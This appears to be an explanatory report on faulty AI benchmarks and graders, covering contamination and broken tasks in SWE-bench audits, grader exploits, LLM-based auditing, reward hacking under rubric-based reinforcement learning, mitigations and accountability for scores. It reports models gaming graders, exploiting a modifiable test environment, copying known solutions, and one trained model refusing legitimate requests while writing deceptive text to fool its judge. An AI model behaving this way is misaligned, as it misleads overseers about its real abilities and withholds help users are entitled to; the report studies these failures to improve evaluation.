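One of the 49 comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python programs. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of code, and a user had complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The task is to make the diagrams show them. The developer who originally fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function before they do anything else. The task description doesn't mention the name, so a model can fix the diagrams, call its function something else, and fail because the tests stop with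 an error before checking any diagrams. The tests served their original purpose well, since the developer only needed to check one particular piece of code.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the tasks or their solutions. The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this setting was probably added around Django 4.1.

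To see how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solutions and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Gemini could do so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to a score.

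The two problems make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the description leaves out, a model that works from the description will probably fail, while one that remembers the original fix will pass, so part of the score measures memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, which it had found to be less contaminated.

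### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In the agent-assisted review, AI agents inspected each task's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the human review, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

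The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). They disagreed most about tests that check too little, the fault the AI agents were worst at spotting. Such tests inflate models' scores by letting incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered this the most common problem on 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

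Other tasks had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were vague or misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

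A model can also pass a broken task. One that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks, so if 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Weak tests may account for some of these passes, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models copied the correct solution from the project's record of past changes. Getting a trustworthy score from SWE-Bench Pro would therefore require rechecking the passes as well as excusing failures on broken tasks.

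### What a sample of failures can show

The figure of 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among those OpenAI chose to audit, not in SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tasks are overrepresented among these. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, for example, 50 (10%) might be so faulty that nobody can pass them. If a model also fails 10% of the 450 sound tasks, it fails 95 tasks in total, and 53% of those are faulty. If a better model fails only 2% of the sound tasks in the same benchmark, it fails 59 in total, and 85% of those are faulty.

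The 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. That is a minimum, since some of the 362 tasks outside the audit may be faulty too.

By contrast, the maintainers in METR's study found only one task in 27 whose tests had rejected a valid patch. METR's patches had also failed, but a single failed attempt, sometimes by a model from mid-2024, is much weaker evidence that a task is flawed than a strong model's repeated failure. METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to accept, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR's study would therefore miss an unfair test if every patch for that task was bad. With only 27 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

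A more serious limitation of auditing failures is that it can find only successes wrongly marked as failures. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and an auditor finds that 15% of the 100 failures should have passed. The corrected score rises from 80% to 83%. But if 10% of the passes were also undeserved, the true score is 75%, and the audit has moved the published score further from the truth.

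Dong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The official graders had failed all 150 of their runs, which came from five benchmarks. People reviewed every run on which the two LLMs disagreed, plus a sample of the others. In 16 runs the grader had rejected work that met the task, and in another seven the task was impossible, for example because a search engine required proof that the user was human. So 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, to five of 23 on WebArena, which often compares text. It remains unknown how many of the passes on these benchmarks were wrong.

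There is good evidence of undeserved passes elsewhere. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that accepted wrong patches. It also cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The exploit worked because the graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent could alter, and relied on the output.

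### Giving graders answers that are known to be wrong

The most direct way to look for undeserved passes is to deliberately submit wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with the official graders of six benchmarks for AI agents. They took correct solutions and damaged them, for instance by leaving out a step or changing a value slightly. They also submitted runs in which the agent did nothing, and correct solutions that differed from the reference. They excluded any task whose reference solution did not pass in their own setup, because a failure on that task could not be attributed to the grader.

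| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36 give full marks to a repair with one block of changes missing |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept an answer that narrowly misses; 23 give full marks for doing nothing |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | 500 | The LLM judge changed its verdict on identical input for 72, and rejected a correct paraphrase for 47 |
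| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 33 | 6 accept a solution or output that breaks a requirement |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept a solution or output that breaks a requirement |

The graders were too lenient more often than too strict. One grader in Agents' Last Exam checks a data-processing task by comparing five totals. It doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

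These figures measure how easily a wrong answer can pass, not how often real agents submit one. An agent that always finishes its repairs would get the same score if DeepSWE's tests became stricter. During training, this difference largely disappears because rewarding a model for incomplete work encourages it to produce more.

An agent's score can also be wrong because the simulated tools it uses are faulty. Bellibatlu and colleagues turned each tool's documentation into a contract, a list of what should be true before and after a call to the tool. They then compared the simulated environment before and after each call. Among 34 tools in four benchmarks, they confirmed seven defects, plus one fault in a grader. They had chosen some of these tools because they already knew of a defect, so 7 out of 34 is not a general defect rate. On AgentDojo, a security benchmark, they eventually covered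 all 25 tools that change the environment, and at least five did not work as documented.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records. When an agent submits a change to a patient's record, the tool replies that the request was executed successfully but changes nothing. The grader treats that reply as evidence. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but the agent is never told about it. The benchmark's success rates for such actions, which ranged from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore show how often a model sent the right request, but are poor evidence that it can update a record and notice when the update fails.

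A defect in a benchmark may not affect its published scores. In the telephone-company tasks of τ²-bench, a tool adds data to a suspended line although the tool's documentation forbids this. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences of actions that trigger the defect. The grader passed all of them, but failed them all after the researchers repaired the tool. However, none of the benchmark's reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, and nobody has measured how often agents do.

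### Audits by language models

Running planted answers requires a working copy of the benchmark, which can be laborious to set up. An LLM can instead read a task's materials and look for contradictions. BenchGuard, built by Tu and colleagues, gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the software environment, and asks it to check them against one another. On ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks in scientific data analysis, it found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. In one, the instruction specified a different data file from the one in the reference solution.

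BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test of what BenchGuard misses. Experts had already reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, correcting 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24, and the best single model identified 13. The audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. The models also flagged a reference solution that silently left out two samples, which the experts had not flagged. Phylo, the company that published the expert revisions, employs some of BenchGuard's developers, although the paper describes the revisions as independent of the system.

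Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a similar method on a much larger scale. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major fault, one that would make the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%. It flagged major faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, but in 41.5% of medical tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks. Mathematics tasks usually have one numerical answer, while many safety tasks need an LLM judge or a complicated rubric, which gives an auditor more to object to.

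Most of these results came from reading the tasks without any record of a model attempting them. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also gave the auditor records of attempts. On average, the audit without these records had found only 53% of the major faults found with them. Some faults, such as a program missing from the test environment, are hard to notice until an agent attempts the task.

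### Who audits the auditing model

An auditing model can report faults that don't exist, so someone has to check its reports. Wang and colleagues had people check 56 of the major faults reported in 12 widely used benchmarks. The reviewers fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all 168 benchmarks, the share of tasks with a major fault would be about 19% rather than 25.7%. This estimate is rough because a task can have several reported faults and the model may have been more or less accurate on other benchmarks.

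Missed faults are harder to count, because an auditor needs an independent list of faults to compare against. Wang and colleagues had such a list for Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had separately repaired 21 issues. The auditing model, here Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of them. BenchGuard's 12 confirmed faults can't serve as an independent list, because BenchGuard itself found them.

Auditors can create their own list of faults by planting them. Bellibatlu and colleagues inserted defects into working tools. Their checker, a conventional program, raised no false alarms on these tools but missed most of the defects, usually because none of its trial calls triggered them, even though the contract covered them. Their audit is therefore more trustworthy when it reports a fault than when it reports none. Zhang and colleagues tried their auditing model on one sound grader and one with a planted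 fault. It judged both correctly, which is reassuring, but the test was very small.

Zhang and colleagues also had a second model try to refute each of the 723 reported faults in Agents' Last Exam, and 158 survived. Most of the rejected reports described real code but exaggerated the problem or objected to something the designers had intended. The researchers then ran 70 test cases against the actual graders, confirming 36 faults and refuting two. Most of the other cases were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in their setup.

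A second model may share the first one's blind spots, and human reviewers also disagree. Dong and colleagues compared the judgments of two LLMs and two groups of people on the same 104 computer-use runs. The share of runs judged to have been wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% for one LLM to 20.2% for one of the human groups. These were the harder cases, because the set included every run on which the LLMs disagreed. Running a test case avoids much of this difficulty. Anyone with a copy of the benchmark can submit the solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" and see that it receives full marks. Deciding whether a task description is too vague still requires judgment.

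### When a developer audits a test of its own models

OpenAI's models compete on both of the benchmarks it audited. When SWE-Bench Pro launched, GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%, according to Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for it. By mid-2026, SWE-Bench Pro was pulling down OpenAI's score in Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had 31 points on it, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests, The Decoder reports. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code running Fable 5 came first with 77.

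OpenAI therefore had something to gain from discrediting SWE-Bench Pro, but its findings may still be correct. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for a different reason. In the earlier audit, OpenAI criticized a benchmark it had curated and published evidence that its own GPT-5.2 was contaminated. Anyone can also confirm that the pylint tests require a name missing from the description. The auditing model that Wang and colleagues used, which had no access to OpenAI's article, flagged that task and the other one OpenAI had singled out as having unfair tests.

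A developer's interests are more likely to affect which benchmark it audits, which tasks it samples and when it publishes. OpenAI chose the first sample from tasks that its own o3 had failed. Excusing those failures would tend to help o3 more than a competitor's model that had failed different tasks. A fairer sample would include tasks that several companies' models had failed and a random selection of passes. The developer would choose the sample before looking at the effect on rankings. Publishing the verdict on every task would let competitors challenge those that lowered their scores.

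Audits done only by outsiders would miss some evidence. OpenAI first noticed the contamination because it could read GPT-5.2's reasoning and knew which tasks the model should not have been able to solve. An outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation to see the same records.

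## Scores used for training and scores used for assessment

When a developer uses a grader's scores as a reward, training makes the model repeat whatever scored well, including answers that the grader wrongly scored high. A judge and rubric that are good enough for assessment may therefore be unsafe for training.

### How a rubric score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, and a training judge scores each one against the question's rubric. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

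advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. The training program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the advantages are +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. Now suppose the judge mistakenly gives the worst answer 0.9. The average rises to 0.675, and training reinforces the worst answer most strongly and discourages the second-best answer, which is now below average. In an exam with a fixed pass mark, the same mistake would affect only the candidate who was misgraded.

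Other mistakes matter less in training than in an exam. If the judge adds 0.1 to every score, the advantages stay the same. Nagl's grader that is always three points too generous would therefore do no harm as a reward.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to training

An assessment score should be accurate on the answers that people or models ordinarily give, while a training reward must stay accurate on the answers a model learns to give because they earn reward. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one kind of empty answer, which a model gives once in 10,000 attempts. This error barely affects a benchmark score. In training, however, the model may happen to give that answer, receive a reward, and give it more often until it writes little else, so that the same judge is wrong almost every time.

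*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders in training and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If errors are random, correct answers still earn more on average than incorrect ones. The difference in average reward is Youden's J, the figure used to correct pass rates. With a J of 0.75, the model in theory learns in the right direction at roughly three-quarters of the normal speed.

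Experiments partly support this. In one study in the review, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of math questions still scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed with only 30% reversed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In another study, the grader gave credit for using a particular word, and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

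Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers got stronger.

Overall agreement can also hide a weakness that matters for rewards. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a judge that only recognizes which questions are hard provides no useful signal. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. The scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Picking the highest-scored of the four answers achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. One reason was that GPT-5 gave identical scores to two-thirds of the pairs of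 answers. On a separate set of pairs, asking it which answer was better raised the figure to 61%. Landesberg studied selection rather than training, and considers overall agreement adequate for comparing models across many questions.

Graders with equal error rates can train models that differ widely in accuracy. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions, using a grader that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. The model's average accuracy was 97.4% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every question, and 84.0% when it was the same for all 64. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so if the grader rejects an answer on 63 questions, the model learns to avoid it on the 64th as well, even though the grader accepts it there.

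The results varied widely between runs, and training a tiny model to multiply is far from ordinary training. Still, two repairs to the grader that removed the same number of errors led to models whose accuracy differed by up to 38 points. Li and colleagues recommend checking whether the wrong answers a grader accepts are ones the model already gives to many questions.

### Models that exploit the judge

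Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues studied it by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with rubrics. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the model's answers against the same rubrics but did not influence the training. Because the answers and rubrics were identical, any difference in scores had to come from the judges.

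Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now considered met but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated how many of these new credits the held-out judges unanimously rejected:

exploitation rate = points for new credits that all three held-out judges reject ÷ points for all new credits

For example, the training judge might newly credit criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. If all three held-out judges reject the 3-point criterion, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is conservative, because the rate would be zero if only two of them rejected it.

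| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with held-out judges before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A high exploitation rate alone doesn't prove reward hacking. A judge that errs at random will newly credit some criteria by mistake at every check, and these mistakes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria once real improvement slows. But random errors would not explain why the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the held-out judges' scores had leveled off. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the medical model's score peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7% when it was trained with the weak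 judge, but rose to about 32% and stayed there with the strong judge. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 analyze all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the training judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. Rubric writers could probably prevent some mistakes of the first kind by putting one requirement in each criterion, as in PRBench.

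The held-out judges also make mistakes. On a balanced measure of accuracy, they scored 79 to 81 out of 100 against the verdicts of medical and science experts. The strong training judge scored 80 and the weak one about 75. The held-out judges were therefore no better than the strong training judge, and some of the 15% to 21% may reflect their own errors. The gap of about five points between the two training judges looks small beside the difference in how much the model exploited them, but each setting had only one training run.

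### Models that exploit gaps in the rubric

A model can also earn undeserved reward when the judge applies the rubric perfectly, because the rubric may omit something important. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The three held-out judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they assessed the answers without it.

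On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had become 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the points in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or avoided a fault. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. A model can therefore gain points by adding material, some of it false.

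The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and count false claims, so their verdicts reflect a different standard rather than a neutral view of quality. Someone who wants exhaustive answers might disagree with them about length, but few patients would accept less accurate answers in exchange for more complete ones.

If a judge awards points that other judges applying the same rubric would not, the judge has failed, and the developer should replace it or change its instructions. If the other judges also award the points but experts consider the answer poor, the rubric has a gap, and its author has to revise the criteria.

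### Which loophole a model finds first

Knowing that a judge has loopholes doesn't tell a developer which one a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict this before training. They studied 14 types of degenerate answers, which contain no real attempt at the question but which some judges accept. For each type they calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it should earn in each training step at the start:

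exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this type × share of these that the judge accepts

Training used 256 answers per step. Suppose a model gives one degenerate answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Its exposure, the expected number of times the judge accepts it per step, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1. A second degenerate answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that the model gives only 0.3% of the time, has an exposure of about 0.7. The model will probably exploit the first answer sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

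The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the model exploited a loophole in 12 runs. In all 12, the first loophole it exploited had the highest exposure. That loophole had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and it was the one the model produced most often in only 2. The model never exploited a loophole with an exposure below 1.92.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether models would exploit it. Researchers trained the same starting models on hard questions with each of two related judges. The models exploited the more accurate judge (97.9%) in all three runs and the less accurate one (93.3%) in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted certain degenerate answers far more often.

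The model exploited the judge only on hard questions, probably because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of 0.54. A degenerate answer to a hard question is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

Lyu and colleagues had to make exploitation likely to study it. Their small model almost never gave degenerate answers on its own, so they first trained it on examples that included them. In the main runs, about a quarter of these examples were degenerate. In three runs without this training, the model exploited no loopholes. The 12 successful predictions came from only three starting models. In six later runs with far fewer degenerate examples, exposure again correctly predicted the first loophole each time. The study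 used math questions with reference answers, so the method still needs testing on rubrics. It also ranks only loopholes that someone has already listed, and a different loophole can become dominant later in training.

### Held-out and stronger judges

Held-out judges can detect reward hacking only if they don't share the training judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several models with judges of different sizes and used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. When the training judges gave a score without reasoning first, their scores for the models kept rising while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges of this kind delayed the problem but didn't prevent it.

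When the training judges reasoned before scoring, the reference judge's scores also rose, but this did not mean the problem was solved. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one model trained this way and found that it was refusing legitimate requests and using deceptive text to persuade the judge that it had answered well. The reference judge kept rewarding this even after they changed its instructions several times. The same small model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, just above DeepSeek-R1. Those answers were judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

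The reference judge wasn't fully independent, since the training judges had learned from its written reasoning. When training judges learned only from its scores, the reference judge could detect the resulting hacking. Two of the small training judges, one of each kind, agreed with the reference judge almost equally well on ordinary answers (85.9 and 85.1 out of 100). Their agreement didn't show which one would train a model that fooled the reference judge. GPT-4.1's failure is more worrying because GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the training judges. A developer who relies on held-out judges should also have people read some of the highest-scoring answers.

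Stronger training judges reduce exploitation, but they cost more to run because the judge has to grade every answer at every step. They also don't fix flaws in the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, training with the strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality found by judges without a rubric, but those judges still preferred the untrained model.

Developers can also stop training before the damage becomes serious. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose that point without outside judges. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the held-out judges' scores. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end, so developers couldn't have used them to decide when to stop. But this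 likelihood measure is based on the rubric, so it can't detect faults that the rubric omits.

### Rubric dropout and rubric repair

A fixed rubric lets a model earn points for the same trick at every step. Rubric dropout makes the trick less reliable by removing a random selection of criteria from the reward each time. In training, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) scored all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so that the comparison among them stayed fair, but they always used the full rubric for evaluation. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the held-out judge.

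Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench-Hard from the held-out judge peaked at 31.2%, then fell while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The table shows the held-out judge's scores with and without dropout.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Best score, no dropout | Best score, 50% dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
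| Medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout raised them by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science across the three model sizes tested. It reduced the decline but didn't stop it. The 8-billion-parameter science model fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. In medicine, removing 60% was slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

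The best scores were similar with and without dropout. A developer who stopped the ordinary science run at its peak would have a much better model than one who used dropout and kept training. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is. Finding the peak takes regular checks by a held-out judge, which in this study cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge.

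Some rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, so when the program removes one, the other still rewards the same trick. If the program removes each criterion independently half the time, it removes both members of a pair only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and removing them together.

Dropout leaves the rubric's gaps in place. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to close them before training starts. One LLM agent writes a poor answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the poor answer now loses points and a reviewing agent approves the new criteria. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that puts Paris in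 Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

After up to seven rounds of repair, the rubrics were 77.1% accurate at identifying the better of two answers, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the researchers trained three small models with rubrics from different methods, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

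The evidence that this prevents reward hacking is indirect. The comparisons used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and Liu and colleagues had already shown that a trained model can fool GPT-4.1. The advantage did persist when the scoring adjusted for length and formatting, which models often exploit. The agent that confirms defects can also be wrong, and the repair then adds a bad criterion to the rubric. A subject expert should therefore review the changes, particularly for medical or legal questions.

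### One public rubric set for training and testing

HealthBench's questions and rubrics are public, so a developer can train on them and then report a HealthBench score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did both in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after ordinary training on HealthBench. In another run, they deliberately weakened the training judge by adding a bonus for answers that praised themselves. The model learned to praise its own answers, and its HealthBench score fell to 36.1.

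The rise to 47.4 could mean that the model gives better medical advice or that it has become better at satisfying HealthBench's criteria, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The fall to 36.1 shows that a benchmark can still reveal some reward hacking after a developer has trained on it. The fall was visible because the benchmark score left out the bonus for self-praise, while the model's reward, which included the bonus, kept climbing. How much the score can reveal therefore depends on what training and testing have in common.

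| Shared by training and testing | What the score can miss | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers that work only on these questions | New questions |
| Rubrics, or different rubrics with the same gaps | Faults that no criterion covers | Experts who assess whole answers without the rubric |
| Judge, or different judges with the same weakness | Answers that persuade the judge but aren't good | A different kind of grader, and people who read a sample |

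Developers often try to address the first problem by keeping some questions out of training. This prevents a model from memorizing the right answers, as coding models did with published solutions, but the other two problems remain. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model never trained on HealthBench, and with the strong judge its HealthBench score improved even though judges without a rubric rated its answers worse overall. HealthBench also gives about 76% of its points for things an answer contains, so its rubrics probably share some of the gaps in the training rubrics.

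Assessing a system with the same judge used to train it can make the result almost meaningless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised itself to improve its score from an LLM judge. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system learned to imitate wording that the judge favored. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told this apart from real progress.

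There is still a good case for training on HealthBench, because physicians wrote its criteria and a developer who wants a model to give better medical answers has few better sources. Students can likewise learn a lot from past exam papers, but their marks on those papers are poor evidence of how they would do on a new exam. After training on HealthBench, a developer can fairly report that the model has learned to meet more of HealthBench's criteria, but shouldn't use the score to claim an advantage over a model that never trained on them.

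### What a developer should disclose

Outsiders usually can't tell from a score whether a developer trained on the benchmark. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends that anyone who uses LLM judges test them with adversarial answers, report how well different judges agree, and release all instructions and settings. The experiments on reward hacking suggest a fuller list for a developer that publishes a model's score:

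- whether the benchmark's questions, rubrics or judge, or close variants of them, played any part in training
- the exact versions and instructions of the training judge and the held-out judges, and the scoring formula
- both sets of scores throughout training, since a final score can't show that quality peaked earlier
- the known loopholes tested, with how often the model produced each one and how often the judge accepted it
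- what experts found when they read a random sample of high-scoring answers
- how the developer chose which version of the model to release

The last item matters because a held-out judge also becomes less independent when it is used to choose a version. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions during training and releases the one that the held-out judge scores highest. That version may have scored highest partly because of the judge's mistakes. The effect is usually much weaker than that of training on the judge's scores, but the published score should still come from a grader that wasn't used to choose the version.

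Full disclosure can help people exploit the judge's loopholes, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data. A developer could limit these risks by naming the held-out judges and publishing their results while keeping some questions private. An outside auditor would then need access to the private questions to check the score.

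## What it means to answer for a score

A developer can disclose everything on that list and still refuse to discuss the score, because disclosure doesn't oblige anyone to answer outsiders' questions or correct mistakes.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European government, but the definition fits grading well. The actor can be a person or an organization, such as an exam board. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, an ombudsman or a manager.

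The consequences only have to be possible, and they can include fines, bad publicity or a veto of the decision. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but they count as forums because a parliament can act on their findings. Bovens also separates accountability from consultation, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. A college that invites students to comment on a draft rubric may improve it, but the college hasn't accounted for any score.

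People also use "responsible" for those who cause an error, deserve blame for it, are legally liable for it or are open about how they score, and one party may fit only some of these descriptions. Suppose an LLM judge gives an applicant's essay 10 points out of 20, and the college rejects everyone below 12. Two experienced examiners later agree that the essay deserved 12. The judge helped cause the error by overlooking a paragraph, but a program can't owe anyone an explanation. The contractor who ran the exam deserves blame because it skipped a test of the judge to meet a deadline. Depending on the law, a court might make the college pay compensation even if nobody there did anything wrong. The college has been transparent, since it published the rubric and the judge's instructions, but publishing them doesn't give the applicant anyone to question.

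Someone is accountable for a score only if they have to explain it to a board that can question the explanation and order a new grade. The head of admissions, for example, can be accountable for a score even if they caused nothing, deserve no blame and owe no money.

### One wrong score, four contributors

The essay lost its two points for different reasons. One criterion required evidence from the sources, but the rubric's author hadn't said whether a paraphrase counts, and the judge gave the essay's paraphrase no credit. The judge also missed a paragraph that plainly met another criterion. The contractor hadn't compared the judge with human graders, and an admissions official applied the cut-off without reading the essay.

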